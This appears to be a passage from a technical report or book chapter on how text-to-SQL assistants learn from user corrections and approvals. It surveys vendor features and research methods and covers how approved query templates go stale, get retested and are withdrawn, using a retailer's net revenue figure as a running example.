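A written rule, such as "Net revenue is sales minus refunds", is available for more questions because the software adds it to the language model's prompt. The model can still fail to apply the rule or apply it incorrectly. Defining net revenue as a measure in the semantic model is more dependable because a query that uses the measure includes its calculation.

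The software could also save the correction in a store of past mistakes and retrieve it when a new question or query looks similar. Or the company could train the model on the correction, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and can affect any query it writes.

| Where the correction goes | What it can change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| This answer only | One figure | Send a new figure |
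| The template | Every question that matches it | Restore the old SQL, if someone kept it |
| A written rule | Any question, if the model follows the rule | Delete or reword the rule |
| The semantic model | Every query that uses the measure | Restore the earlier definition |
| A store of past mistakes | Questions or queries that look similar | Delete the entry and anything the software derived from it |
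| The model itself | Any query, in ways that are hard to predict | Return to an earlier version of the model |

If the analyst deletes a bad rule after three months, the templates that people approved while it applied are still in the store, and somebody has to find them.

*MEM-SQL* describes a record that would help with this. Its software breaks each stored query into reusable pieces and merges pieces that match existing ones. It also links each original query to every piece made from it, merged with it or already covering the same ground. If the analyst's correction turned out to be wrong, she could use these links to find everything that came from it. She could also see when a piece has a second, sound source, and so avoid deleting something that finance got right. But the paper's tests kept the store fixed, so they give no evidence on how well removal works.

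### What products do with feedback

Many products don't learn from a rejection alone. Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent* describes three responses to the question "Is this correct?" under each answer: Yes, Fix it and Request review. A user who chooses Fix it can explain the problem and have Genie try again, but this affects only that answer. Databricks states that user feedback alone doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Microsoft's *Test and monitor a Genie Space*, an older guide to the same product, says the same.

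Later answers change only if someone with permission to edit the agent acts. They can correct the SQL, run it and select "Add as instruction", which stores the question and query as an example. They can also describe the problem to the assistant Genie Code, which proposes changes for them to accept. In Databricks' example, the editor explains that the company's first quarter runs from February to April.

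This separation prevents one mistaken user from changing everybody's figures, but a correct complaint has no lasting effect if no one reads it. Genie Code can summarise six months of feedback, with links to the conversations it came from, but someone has to ask for the summary. If a user has set her conversation to private, the agent's managers can see her question but not the full exchange or the results, so the fault is harder to find.

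Snowflake's instructions for reviewing suggestions don't mention a way to record why someone dismissed one. A dismissed suggestion may also return after a refresh, so reviewers may see the same faulty query several times. If they catch it 60% of the time and each review is independent, the chance that someone approves it within five showings is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. An analyst who remembers the query will catch it more often, but a colleague who has never seen it won't know that anyone objected.

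Positive feedback can have more effect. WisdomAI, another company that sells database question-answering software, has a thumbs-up button much like the Kyvos button described earlier. After the user clicks it and confirms or edits the wording of the question, the software saves the query for reuse. A manager who clicks thumbs-up to mean "thanks, that's what I needed" could therefore create a template in WisdomAI, whereas the same click in Genie only records feedback and doesn't change Genie's behaviour.

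WisdomAI also recommends pairing stored queries with written rules about what not to do. In its example, a table repeats a country's population in the row for each of its states, and the rule is to "never sum" that column across rows for the same country. An administrator can reopen the conversation in which someone approved a query, which makes it easier to see what that person was trying to do.

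### How one approval produces more candidates

Snowflake's optimisation feature uses approved queries to suggest more general definitions. In Snowflake's example, a verified query answers the question "How many active users did we have last month?" The software infers from the SQL how the company defines "active" and suggests adding a filter called `is_active` to the customer table. If a reviewer accepts the filter, it can improve answers to other questions about active users, including questions that don't resemble any verified query.

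The process can start from a single verified query. The software may run each verified query up to four times, so dozens of slow queries can take hours. It can suggest filters, measures, descriptions, synonyms and written instructions. Snowflake describes the process as a feedback loop in which the software suggests common questions, people verify the queries, and the software uses the verified queries to generate broader definitions and better suggestions.

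This could help the retailer a lot. The software might use the corrected revenue query to derive a net revenue measure that subtracts refunds, which would also correct the answers to questions about stores and products that nobody has reviewed yet. But if it used the faulty query, it might derive a measure that only adds up order amounts.

The extra review gives people another chance to notice the fault. Someone in finance may find it easier to judge a measure defined in one line as the sum of order amounts than a full query. But once a reviewer has accepted that definition, later candidates that use the measure will all agree with it. Ten queries that calculate net revenue the same way look like strong evidence that the definition is correct, although they may all depend on one analyst's decision.

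The loop also creates work. Suppose each approval leads on average to *r* further approvals. If *r* is less than 1, an initial *n* approvals eventually become:

total approvals = *n* / (1 − *r*)

If each approval leads to an average of *r* more, ten approvals grow to 20 when *r* is 0.5 and to 100 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* stays at 1 or more, the suggestions never run out. In practice *r* should fall as the semantic model fills up, and a company can also run the optimisation less often.

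### Learning from an expert's corrections

In *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025) at the bank JPMorganChase tested how much a system can gain from detailed corrections. They took questions about 11 databases from the development set of BIRD, a benchmark described earlier, and used half of each database's questions for learning and half for testing.

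An AI agent based on GPT-4o wrote a query for each question in the learning half. A simulated expert, also based on GPT-4o, had the correct SQL and notes from the benchmark's creators. The expert ran the agent's query, compared the result with the correct one and explained any mistake. The agent revised its query until it was correct, or until the conversation reached 25 steps or grew too long for the model.

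After each success, the agent saved the question with the SQL. In some versions, it also listed its mistakes, picked out the information that had corrected them and rephrased that information as general facts. It could then save reusable pieces of SQL and facts about the database separately. One type of agent wrote each query in a single step from a fixed prompt, while the other worked step by step and chose what to look up.

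With the expert's help, both types got about 92% of the learning questions right. The researchers then took the expert away and tested both types on the same questions and, separately, on the questions from the other half.

| Agent and what it had stored | Same questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, nothing | 35.1% | 34.1% |
| Single step, questions with SQL | 77.4% | 47.0% |
| Single step, also written lessons | 64.5% | 43.7% |
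| Step by step, nothing | 32.9% | 32.4% |
| Step by step, questions with SQL | 76.9% | 49.4% |
| Step by step, also written lessons | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| Step by step, also pieces of SQL | 81.3% | 49.5% |
| Step by step, also database facts | 81.7% | 51.3% |

The expert's corrections helped the agent a great deal, even with questions it hadn't seen. But the best version still got almost half of the new questions wrong. It also got 18% of the old ones wrong, although the expert had already guided it to the correct SQL for 92% of them. The agent wrote a new query each time, using the stored ones as examples. Software that found the right stored query and ran it unchanged would have answered that 92% correctly.

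Most of the improvement came from storing correct queries. For the step-by-step agent, this accounted for 17 of the 19 points gained on new questions, and the fuller versions differed too little to rank. The single-step agent did worse with written lessons than without them. Cook and colleagues found that agents given the lessons made fewer mistakes in joins and totals but more in details such as filters. A company that has to choose should probably store the corrected query first, and review any AI-written lesson as well.

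The simulated expert also had some advantages over a real reviewer, because it had the answer, never got tired and explained every mistake. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing with unreliable feedback. Even the simulated expert could teach the model something wrong, because it judged queries against BIRD's own SQL, and Jin and Zhu found errors in about half of the BIRD examples they audited. The experiment also used a model that is now well out of date.

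### Guidelines, notebooks and inferred preferences

An earlier study, *MAGIC* (Askari, Poelitz and Tang, 2024), also turned corrections into reusable guidance, using three AI agents to write a guideline from a system's mistakes. A feedback agent compares a wrong query with the right one and explains the error. A correction agent uses the explanation to try to fix the query, without seeing the right one. If the fix fails, a manager agent rewrites both agents' instructions and they try again, for up to five rounds. The manager then incorporates the explanations that led to successful fixes into the guideline, ten at a time. When a GPT-4 system used the finished guideline to revise all its queries on BIRD's development set, its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.6%.

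In *Leveraging Prior Experience*, Chu, Wang and Qin (2024) modelled their method on the notebooks students use to record mistakes. Their system keeps one notebook of correct queries with the reasoning behind them, and another of wrong queries, each with a tip for avoiding the error. For a new question, it writes three queries, one using examples from the first notebook, one from the second and one from an equal mix of both, and compares the results. Accuracy was about 5% higher on average when the notes came from the databases in use than when they came from 1,000 questions about other databases.

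Both methods, like Cook and colleagues', depend on knowing the right answer. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only the user's edits. Its framework, PRELUDE, treats each edit as evidence of an unstated preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that best explains an edit. For later documents, it retrieves and combines the descriptions from similar cases.

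Over 200 documents per task, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. GPT-4 played the user, following preferences the researchers had written, and three people also edited a small sample of summaries. The method is better suited to style than to facts, because a user's edit to a summary shows what they want, but their edit to SQL can be wrong.

More recent systems store individual corrections. Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, had a small language model try to repair its own queries, with up to seven attempts each. The model could look up earlier repair attempts, both successful and failed. On the Spider benchmark, this memory raised final accuracy from 66.3% to 69.8%. On BIRD, the gain was about one point and could be due to chance. Memories from the same database were the most useful, in line with Chu and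 colleagues' result.

### A local fix applied too widely

An analyst in a hurry might write the refund rule as "Always subtract refunds from revenue." This corrects the net revenue calculation, but when a manager asks for gross revenue in the West, the model subtracts refunds and returns $940,000 instead of $1,000,000. The analyst doesn't notice the error because she has tested only the question that prompted the rule.

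In the *MAGIC* experiments, Askari and colleagues tested a guideline that human experts had written for another system to repair queries that fail to run. Accuracy hardly changed when they applied it only to such queries, but fell from 56.5% to 46.1% when they had the model revise every query under it. A second guideline by human experts slightly raised accuracy on queries already known to be wrong and slightly lowered it on the full set.

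When Gao and colleagues tested alternatives to CIPHER that inferred a single preference from all of a user's edits, whatever the document, the simulated user had to edit summaries 20% to 35% more than with no learning. The user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a story for news articles, so any single description was wrong for most documents. The same approach reduced editing for emails, where one description fitted better.

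*MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply each correction only where it is needed. Suppose the retailer's analyst once corrected a query by subtracting refunds and stopping "North" from matching "Northeast". A later query for gross revenue in the North needs only the second change. Software that reuses the whole correction would fix the region but wrongly subtract refunds.

MIRA first splits the correction into groups of edits that depend on each other, then reverses one group at a time while keeping the others. A language model compares the versions with and without that group, using the question and facts from the database, to decide whether the group repairs a real error. MIRA stores each confirmed repair separately, with the conditions for using it, the parts of a query it should leave unchanged and a check to run on the data.

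For a new query, MIRA retrieves repairs that look relevant and applies one only if the question calls for it and the query contains the error. If the rewritten query doesn't run, MIRA keeps the original. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,785 queries, 655 wrong and 1,130 right. MIRA repaired 261 and broke 18, while MAGIC repaired 247 and broke 80. On a subset of 371 queries, the full system repaired 42 and broke 3. A version that stored each correction whole repaired 29 and broke 10, and one that didn't check whether the error was present repaired 40 and broke 14.

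A correction method does more harm as the queries it revises get better, because there are fewer faults to repair and more sound queries to break. If *p* is the share of queries that are faulty, *g* the share of faulty ones it repairs and *b* the share of sound ones it breaks, the method helps only when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*. The break-even point is:

*p* = *b* / (*g* + *b*)

The table applies this to three of the methods Liu and colleagues tested. SHARE uses a model trained specially to correct SQL. The last two columns are for a hypothetical 1,000 queries, of which 100 are faulty.

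| Method | Faulty queries repaired | Sound queries broken | Break-even share of faulty queries | Repaired out of 100 | Broken out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 39.8% | 1.6% | 4% | 40 | 14 |
| MAGIC | 37.7% | 7.1% | 16% | 38 | 64 |
| SHARE | 34.8% | 10.4% | 23% | 35 | 93 |

All three methods improved accuracy in the test, where 37% of queries were faulty. If only 10% were faulty, two of the methods would lower accuracy, assuming they still fixed faulty queries and broke correct ones at the same rates. Approved templates should have an even lower error rate, so letting software revise them without another review is a bad idea even with the best of these methods.

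In the same test, SHARE and another method with a trained component improved accuracy on BIRD but lowered it by about 1.5 points on a benchmark of scientific databases. Liu and colleagues gave MIRA confirmed corrections from the databases used in the test, and a company would first have to collect such corrections. MAGIC beat MIRA by four points in one of the six combinations of benchmark and query-writing system.

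### Reviewers who disagree

Two careful reviewers can correct the same query in opposite directions, each seeing the other's version as an error. Suppose $15,000 of the West's $60,000 in September refunds was for goods sold in August. Finance subtracts all refunds paid in September and gets $940,000. The sales director subtracts only the refunds for September orders and gets $955,000.

When two reviewers disagree about how to calculate a figure, more feedback from them makes the result less consistent. If they both edit the template, the figure depends on who edited it last. If they both add written rules, the model might follow either one, and the figure could change from day to day.

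The retailer should give the two measures different names and make one person responsible for each definition. Before applying a correction that contradicts an earlier one, the software could show the second reviewer who made the earlier correction and why. This requires the reason to have been recorded, and often it isn't.

### Rejections without a reason

An analyst may dismiss a revenue query because it leaves out refunds, because she thinks it duplicates another template, or because she thinks nobody needs the figure. Only the first reason calls for a new definition of revenue, but the software records the same click for all three.

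A language model can guess the reason for a rejection or correction, but not very reliably. CIPHER's best version for summaries could compare the text before and after each edit, yet the preference it inferred was closest to the correct one of five only 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A rejection with no explanation gives a model less information than an edit does.

The experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests that records of failure alone add little. When the researchers removed the failed attempts from the store and kept the successful repairs, accuracy fell by only about 0.1 percentage points on each benchmark, well within the normal variation. Vo and colleagues think the successful repairs had already guided the model towards the right approach. A corrected query contains the table and calculation that the model needs, whereas a note that a query was wrong only rules out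 that query.

### Feedback only on what people saw

Reviewers can correct only what the software shows them. If the retailer's managers never ask about net revenue by supplier, nobody will find out that the model gets it wrong. In Cook and colleagues' study, accuracy on new questions tended to rise with the share of them that needed knowledge similar to what was already stored.

Mistaken rejections do more harm if the software uses past decisions to choose which queries to show. Suppose reviewers reject the first few queries that correctly include the refunds table because the joins look complicated. Software that ranks suggestions by their chance of acceptance would then show fewer queries like them. Reviewers would mostly see and approve queries that leave out refunds, which would reinforce the ranking and give them fewer chances to accept a correct one.

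Showing the analyst some candidates regardless of their rank would help her see whether the software was hiding good ones. If two of the retailer's 32 weekly candidates came at random from those the software would otherwise have hidden, she would look at about 100 of these a year.

### Careless approvals as correct examples

A system that learns from approvals will also learn the mistakes that reviewers miss. In the earlier example, the retailer's analyst catches 90% of SQL mistakes but only 10% of broken business rules, so she approves nine out of ten queries that wrongly ignore refunds. Software that treats her decisions as the right answers will therefore learn to ignore refunds, because most of the queries that did so were approved.

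A system can also treat a lack of edits as approval. If a user leaves a response almost unedited, CIPHER records the preference it used as correct. This was reasonable in the experiment because the simulated user checked every response and edited any that fell short. But a real manager who is late for a meeting may leave a figure such as $1,000,000 unedited without checking it.

It would be safer to record answers that somebody checked separately from those that nobody questioned. Only checked answers should become examples, and preferably only when the record includes what the reviewer compared them with, such as finance's figure for the month. Companies that plant errors to test reviewers can also give less weight to approvals of the kinds of query in which reviewers miss the most errors.

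### A correction process that ends

A company can avoid many of these problems by following the same steps in the same order after each rejection, and by setting a point at which it stops asking the model to try again. The steps below combine parts of the systems above, but no published study seems to have tested the whole sequence.

The reviewer starts by choosing a reason from a short list, which takes a few seconds and determines what can change.

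| Reason for rejection | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Breaks a business rule | The owner of the definition decides whether to change it |
| Contains an SQL mistake | The model or a person repairs this query |
| Answers a different question | Someone rewrites the question and leaves the SQL alone |
| Duplicate or not needed | The software hides it from all reviewers and learns nothing about its SQL |
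| Reviewer can't tell | It goes to somebody else |

For the missing refunds, the analyst chooses the first reason. The software or the analyst then drafts one change and states where it applies. Here the drafted change is the rule "Always subtract refunds from revenue," which is too broad.

Before the rule takes effect, the software reruns earlier approved questions with and without it. Suppose the rule changes six of 40 results, five for net revenue and one for gross revenue. The analyst needs to check only those six. She sees from the gross revenue result that the rule is too broad, so she limits it to net revenue and runs the test again. Now only the five net revenue results change, and she and finance review them before the company adopts the rule.

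When a result changes, a person has to decide whether the new version or the approved answer is right, since the approved answer may be faulty. Databricks provides for this in Genie's benchmarks, which hold up to 500 test questions. Editors can rerun a selection of them and replace an expected answer with a better one. Replacing an answer needs as much care as approving one, because an editor who does it to clear a failed test can make an error the new expected answer.

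The test questions also have to be able to reveal the change. Genie counts two numbers as equal if they round to the same four significant digits, so a query that ignores refunds would pass in a month with sales of $1,200,000 and refunds of $400. The month of the product recall would be a much better test.

Finally, the number of attempts needs a limit. MAGIC allows five rounds, Vo and colleagues allow seven attempts, and Cook and colleagues allow 25 steps, but those limits were for machines, whose time matters little. SQLGenie stops when its critic model finds no more errors. When a person has to review each attempt, the limit should depend on that person's time.

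Suppose a review takes *m* minutes, writing the query herself takes *h* minutes, and the model's next attempt has a chance *q* of being right. If she allows one more attempt and then writes the query if it fails, she spends on average *m* + (1 − *q*)*h* minutes. This is less than *h* only when:

*q* > *m* / *h*

At the earlier figures of 15 minutes to review a query and 40 to write one, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 37.5%. That is a high probability to expect from a model told only that its last attempt was wrong. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the model received little more than that and some similar past cases, and after up to seven attempts it had repaired 27% of the faulty queries on Spider and 16% on BIRD. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, an expert explained each mistake, and the agents eventually repaired nearly nine in ten.

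The two experiments used very different models, and the expert knew the answers, so the explanations can't account for the whole gap. Still, it makes sense to allow another attempt when the reviewer has new information to give the model, and otherwise to stop after one or two attempts. The analyst then writes the query herself. Someone else should review it before the company stores it, since she can also make mistakes.

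## When an approval expires or must be withdrawn

A template can also go wrong after reviewers have corrected and approved it, even if nobody changes its text. The result depends on the columns it reads, the business definitions behind it, the model that fills in the blanks and the purpose the figure serves, and any of these can change.

### How a sound template becomes wrong

Suppose finance and an analyst have approved this version of the retailer's template, which subtracts refunds in the month the retailer pays them:

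```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
   WHERE region = :region
     AND order_date >= :month_start
     AND order_date < DATEADD('month', 1, :month_start))
- (SELECT COALESCE(SUM(amount), 0) FROM refunds
   WHERE region = :region
     AND refund_date >= :month_start
     AND refund_date < DATEADD('month', 1, :month_start))
AS net_revenue
```

For the West in September 2026, it returns the correct figure of $940,000. The table shows what the same text would return after various changes.

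| Change | Result for the West | Does the database report an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renames the `amount` column in `orders` | No figure | Yes |
| That column starts to include 8% sales tax | $1,020,000 instead of $940,000 | No |
| Finance decides to subtract $20,000 of loyalty credits too | $940,000 instead of $920,000 | No |
| A new model, asked on 7 October for "last month", fills in 7 September | Net revenue from 7 September to 6 October | No |
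| A new model fills in "Western" instead of "West" | A blank | No, but the manager will notice |
| The sales director uses the figure for bonuses, which depend on the month of sale | $940,000 instead of $955,000 | No |

Only the renamed column stops the query, so the retailer finds out the next time the template runs. Most of the other changes produce a believable number, so the retailer may not notice the problem. Fixing queries after a rename still takes work. *EvoSchema* (2026), which tests how well models write SQL when a database changes, had to revise every reference query that used a renamed column.

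Snowflake's verified queries are less likely to break when a database column is renamed, because they use the semantic model's names for columns. An editor can update one line of the model and leave the queries alone. But editing that line can also change what the queries calculate. Snowflake's sample model defines profit as `amt - cst`, the sale amount minus the cost. If an editor also subtracted shipping, the verified query for California's profit would return a smaller figure. The query's text would be unchanged, and the record would still show that Jane Doe verified it in April 2024.

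*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends defining measures such as revenue in one place so that every query calculates them the same way. A new definition of net revenue then reaches every template that uses the measure, including any for which it is wrong. A template that spells out the calculation, like the one above, keeps the old definition until somebody edits it. In both cases, someone needs to review the template again after finance changes the rule. Finance also has to decide whether the new rule applies to earlier months, since a manager may ask for September's figure next year.

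An approved answer can also drop out of use unnoticed. Microsoft explains that Copilot in Power BI stops returning a verified answer if someone hides a field the answer uses, and the only visible sign may be a missing checkmark. Verified answers can miss corrections too, because each one starts as a copy of a chart in a report and does not change if an analyst later fixes the chart.

### What an approval record should hold

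A later user can't tell whether an approval still applies without knowing what the reviewer approved and under what conditions. For the retailer's template, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The SQL above, in full |
| Purpose | Monthly management reports, not bonuses |
| Permitted values | Region: one of the names in the regions table. Month: the first day of a month |
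| Evidence seen | Finance's figure of $940,000 for the West in September 2026, the month of the product recall, and an order with two refunds |
| Reviewers | Finance for the definition, Maria Keller for the SQL |
| Date | 1 October 2026 |
| Versions | Net revenue definition 3, semantic model 14, review policy 2, and the model that filled in the blanks during testing |

Snowflake's format lacks most of these fields. Databricks lets authors describe permitted values in comments, but the comments only guide the model. If the software enforced the rule that the start date must be the first of the month, it would reject 7 September with an error message instead of letting the mistake go unnoticed.

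When finance adopts definition 4, software can use the version numbers to list every template approved under definition 3. The evidence saves the next reviewer time, because she can repeat the same three checks instead of inventing new ones, and it also shows her what nobody checked.

*Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) proposes storing approvals as searchable objects, with a snapshot of the information available for each decision. Links would connect each object to whatever it depends on, and each replacement to the version it replaced. The paper presents this as a concept and doesn't evaluate it, but the links would be useful when the retailer has to withdraw something.

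### Tying an approval to a text and a policy

An approval record does little good if the software never checks it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for workflows that end in an action that is hard to undo, such as merging AI-written code or publishing a translation. The paper points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify the version she saw or the policy in force. If the agent also holds the credential for merging code, it can merge without her approval.

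In their design, only one program, the commit adapter, holds that credential. When a reviewer decides, the software adds a record to a ledger that accepts additions but no changes. The record includes a hash of the approved item, a short code calculated from its exact contents, so that altering a single character gives a different code. The adapter carries out the action only if four conditions hold:

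- The workflow went through the approval step that its particular path required.
- The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger state that the software fixed when this run began.
- The item about to take effect has the same hash as the approved one. If the reviewer edited the item, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result.
- Any earlier decision or automatic rule that stands in for a new review passes its own tests.

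An earlier decision can be reused only if the policy version is the same, the context matches and the original reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. The software ignores harmless differences such as line endings, but otherwise requires an exact match. For code, the context includes the repository, the changes and the results of automatic checks. Each reuse creates a new record that points to the original decision.

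If the retailer adopted this scheme, a new version of its review policy would end the reuse of earlier approvals, even for identical SQL. If the context included the definition of net revenue, any change finance made to that definition would also end reuse. The retailer would need to adapt the scheme, because it covers irreversible actions and a revenue query only reads data. Under an exact-match rule, the East could also count as a new context and need another review, unless the approval covered the whole list of permitted regions.

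Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how many reviews people could avoid by reusing earlier decisions. They replayed 271,035 records of people's decisions on AI-written code, machine translations and writing suggestions. When the context matched an earlier case, the software applied the earlier decision, and the researchers compared it with the person's actual decision. They then added rules that skipped review for documentation-only code changes and for short, low-risk translations that passed automatic checks.

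| Type of work | Records | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement, all cases | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The disagreement figures look low partly because they include the cases that people still reviewed. In cases where reuse or a rule replaced human review, disagreement was about 1% for code, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions, which had no rule.

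The translation rule did especially badly, with roughly 63% of the extra reviews it avoided ending in disagreement. The ledger recorded which rule had replaced each decision, so Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace the problem to this one. A keyword search linked 3,444 of the 25,004 disagreements among avoided translation reviews to things the rule's checks didn't cover, mostly awkward phrasing and word order, but the other 86% remain unexplained.

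Even without the rule, about a third of the reused translation decisions differed from what the person did. This may be partly because the match required the same source passage and language pair but not the same machine translation, and partly because translators differ in taste. The result suggests that the criteria for matching templates need to be chosen carefully. If they leave out the purpose, for example, an approval given for management reports could carry over to bonuses.

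Disagreement doesn't prove error, since the recorded decision could have been the careless one. More importantly, all this evidence comes from reconstructing past decisions, and nobody has compared the design with an approval process in actual use. The public records contained no reviewer credentials, so the replay couldn't test the credential requirement on real data. The design allows only one decision-maker at each step, so finance and an analyst can't approve a step jointly. A valid record proves only that the approval covers the action, not that the reviewer was right.

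### Rerunning stored questions after each change

Regression testing can find some of the silent failures. After each change, the software reruns a set of stored questions and checks whether answers that used to be right still are. Snowflake reports how many verified queries its service once answered correctly but now gets wrong. Databricks recommends including two to four phrasings of the same question, because users word questions differently.

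In *How to Build Production-Ready Genie Spaces, and Build Trust Along the Way*, Pareek and Lind give a marketing example in which they wrote 13 test questions and reran them as they improved Genie's set-up. Accuracy rose from zero to 54% after they clarified the tables, the links between them and the values they contained, then to 77% with example queries and 100% with written rules.

Genie didn't see the expected SQL, but Pareek and Lind chose each improvement by looking at which questions still failed, so the 100% shows only that the set-up handles those 13 questions. Even if the questions had been new, 13 out of 13 would give a 95% interval of 77% to 100%, by the formula used earlier for seeded errors. Their next step was to let users test the set-up, which should bring in questions that nobody had tuned it for.

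The test becomes circular when an approved query serves as both an example and the expected answer. Genie's menu lets an editor save the same response for either use. If she saves the original faulty revenue query for both, Genie can copy the example, and the test will rate the copy "Good" because it exactly matches the expected answer. The retailer then gets a perfect score even though its managers still see the wrong revenue figure of $1,000,000.

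Snowflake prevents this direct copying. Before a test, it makes a temporary copy of the semantic model and removes the verified queries it is about to test. But it may already have derived filters and measures from those queries, and the documentation mentions removing only the queries. An "Improve" button also analyses the failed tests and suggests changes to the semantic model. If the expected answers leave out refunds, the suggested changes could make the model leave them out too, and the next score would go up.

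Taking a query out also means the test measures how well the service does without it. To check whether the template itself is still right, the retailer needs an expected figure from another source. In Snowflake's evaluations and in Genie's chat mode, the software compares the results of the new query with those of the expected SQL. If `amount` now includes sales tax, both queries can return $1,020,000, and the test passes. Finance's stored figure of $940,000 for the West in September 2026 would expose the change. If only new orders include the tax, the September total will still match, so finance should supply a new figure every month.

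Test questions should name their dates, because the right answer to "last month" keeps changing. Snowflake gives similar advice.

The scoring can also change. An older copy of Databricks' guide rates a result with extra columns as "Good", while the current one rates it as "Bad", so measured accuracy could fall without any change to the queries. Snowflake uses a language model as the judge. On 13 October 2026, evaluations that didn't specify a version of the scoring method moved to one with a newer judge model. Those tied to the oldest version stopped working the next day, when its judge model was retired.

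Snowflake's *Version targeting for Cortex Agent and Cortex Analyst evaluations* (2026) describes how to hold the scoring version constant and, for agents, the version under test as well. Holding both constant makes it easier to tell what caused a drop in scores. Scores can still vary because the service writes new SQL each time, so Snowflake advises running the same test several times to learn the normal range before setting an alarm.

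### How often to review again

Tests won't catch every change, so people need to review old templates from time to time. The simplest policy is to give every approval an expiry date. If the retailer has 350 templates and spends 10 minutes a year reviewing each one, the reviews take about 58 hours a year, or 67 minutes a week. The analyst has 600 minutes a week for reviews and already uses 80% of them, so this would leave less than an hour a week to spare.

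With yearly reviews, a template that goes wrong at a random time stays in use for six more months on average, even if the reviewer catches every fault. If she catches 60% of faults at each review, the average rises to 14 months. A template that runs 37 times a year would produce about 43 wrong answers in those 14 months. Quarterly reviews would find faults sooner but take 233 hours a year.

A second policy is to review templates when something they depend on changes, and a third is to check a random sample of recent answers. The hours below are based on 10 minutes per review.

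| Policy | Reviews in a year | Hours | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | All 350 templates, once each | 58 | Faults that arise soon after a review, for up to a year |
| Review after a change | 120, from six changes that affect 20 templates each | 20 | Changes that nobody records, and new purposes |
| Sampling by use | 260, or five answers a week | 43 | Faults in templates that seldom run |

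Review after a change is quick if the retailer knows which templates depend on the part that changed. It takes much longer when a change affects every template. Replacing the model that fills in the blanks could require 350 reviews, unless automatic tests first narrow them down to the templates whose results changed. If one version number covered the entire semantic model, correcting a spelling mistake in a description would void every approval. Giving each definition its own version avoids this.

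Sampling by use concentrates on the templates that affect the most answers. A template that accounts for 1% of all runs has a 93% chance of being sampled at least once in a year, and an average template has a 52% chance. A tax calculation that runs once among 13,100 answers has about a 2% chance. Sampling also shows the reviewer the question somebody asked, so she may spot that the sales director is using the figure for bonuses.

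The policies work better together. The retailer could review templates after changes (20 hours), sample three answers a week (26 hours) and set a yearly expiry date only for the 30 rarely used templates whose errors would cost the most (5 hours). This would take 51 hours, less than the blanket yearly review. These totals depend on assumed numbers, which the retailer should replace with its own.

An expiry date also has to have some effect, or people will ignore it. Disabling an expired template could be worse than leaving it in use, because the software would go back to writing new SQL that nobody has checked. A reasonable compromise is to keep using the template but remove its "verified" label until somebody renews it. Reviewers are especially likely to approve renewals without checking them, since almost all the templates will be fine, so it makes sense to include some with deliberate errors.

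### Withdrawing a template

When a reviewer finds a faulty template, the wrong answers people already have are a bigger problem than new errors. Editing or deleting the template stops most new errors, though not always immediately. Microsoft says verified answers created in Power BI Desktop usually take about 15 minutes to update after publication, and users may need to refresh Copilot.

Suppose finance discovers that the revenue template has been wrong for three months. At 40 runs a month, it has given 120 wrong answers. Snowflake's request log can help find them. According to Snowflake's *CORTEX_ANALYST_REQUESTS_V view*, each entry holds the time, the user, the question, the generated SQL and the full response. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, the response names the verified query used and includes its text, date and verifier. The analyst can therefore search the log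 for the faulty query and list the people who received its answers.

The list won't include answers that used a measure derived from the query, so she also has to search the generated SQL for that measure. The response contains SQL but not the figure the manager saw, and rerunning the SQL may give a different figure if the data has changed since. In Genie, people with permission to manage an agent can permanently delete a conversation for everyone, so the retailer should collect its evidence before anyone deletes the conversations.

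Correcting the 120 answers may take less work than it seems. If the managers asked about four regions over three months, only 12 different figures need to be recalculated. Each manager should then get a message with the original question and date, the wrong figure, the right one and the reason for the difference. Whoever sends it should also ask where else the figure was used, because the log can't show who copied it into a budget or a presentation. People who used it for something hard to reverse, such as paying bonuses, should be told first.

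The analyst then has to find what depends on the template, including definitions derived from it, tests that use it as the expected answer, and other templates that reviewers approved because they matched it. Links like those that Quinto and colleagues propose, or those described in *MEM-SQL*, would help the analyst list these items and see which ones have other support and may only need another look.

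Marking the faulty template as withdrawn, with the reason, is safer than deleting it. Snowflake's software suggests frequent queries that don't resemble a stored one, so a faulty query that ran 120 times in three months could soon return to the review queue after someone deletes it. Storing the corrected version in its place makes this less likely, and if the faulty query does return, the next reviewer could learn from the withdrawal note why her colleagues withdrew it.
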